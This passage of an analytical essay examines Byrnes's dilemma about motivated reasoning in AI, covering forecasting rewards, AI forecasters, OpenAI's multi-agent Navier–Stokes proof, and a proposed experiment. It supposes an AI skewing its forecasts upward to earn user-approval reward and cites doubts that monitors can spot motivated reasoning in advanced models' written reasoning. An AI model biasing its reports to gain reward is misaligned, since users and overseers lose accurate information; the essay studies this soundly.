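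Byrnes likes the idea but wouldn't want forecasting to be an agent's only motivation. Adding other rewards brings the problem back if they depend on the same forecasts. If the AI also earns 0.2 × f because its users like good news, it maximizes its total reward by forecasting p + 0.1, or 30% for a door that opens 20% of the time. Forecasting rewards also cover only questions that someone eventually settles.

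AI systems adapted for forecasting already exist. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that some of their users are making large profits on prediction markets. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, replies in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that nobody has yet run a proper contest between these systems and its best human forecasters. Neither source addresses whether training on forecasts makes an AI less prone to motivated reasoning about its own plans.

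### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Byrnes's dilemma would fail if an AI that couldn't direct its own thinking did innovative science. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the work took 88 hours. So AI can now do innovative work, at least in mathematics, but this counts against the dilemma only if these agents couldn't direct their own thinking.

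To a large extent they could. They could read from a stored copy of the internet and run code, and they sent each other 2.7 million messages. That makes them very different from GPT-4 answering a question. But people made some of the most important choices. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The researchers chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success on a related question, and passed useful ideas between groups.

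The proof therefore doesn't refute the third step of the dilemma, because the agents that found it had much of the freedom that Byrnes thinks innovation requires. His examples hold up less well, since the proof shows that systems built from language models no longer belong in the same category as GPT-4. Byrnes has also written that he doesn't think language models will scale to AGI, and the proof doesn't settle that. One could also argue that people supplied the direction and the agents only searched. In that case, an AI without full control of its own thinking has done innovative science, and the third step is false unless it refers to science without human help.

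The second step implies that the agents would do some motivated reasoning if they could direct their own thinking. Howe and Carroll found motivated reasoning in much smaller models trained by reinforcement learning. A sufficiently strong model could recognise it in a weaker model's written reasoning, but they questioned whether any model could reliably recognise it in the reasoning of the most advanced models.

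Motivated reasoning could do little harm to the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI assigned some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so no group had to look for flaws in its own preferred answer. The finished proof then had to pass Lean, a program that checks every logical step. If an agent had persuaded itself of a false lemma, this check would have revealed the mistake.

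Most of science has no equivalent of Lean, so a test of the second step should use questions whose answers the agents can't check. Researchers could reward two groups of agents for arguing that a drug works, letting one group choose which trials to read and giving the other a random sample. They could then ask both groups to forecast the result of a trial that neither has seen, rewarding only accuracy. If Byrnes is right, the group that chose its trials should be more optimistic, even if no gradient from the first reward reaches the world model.
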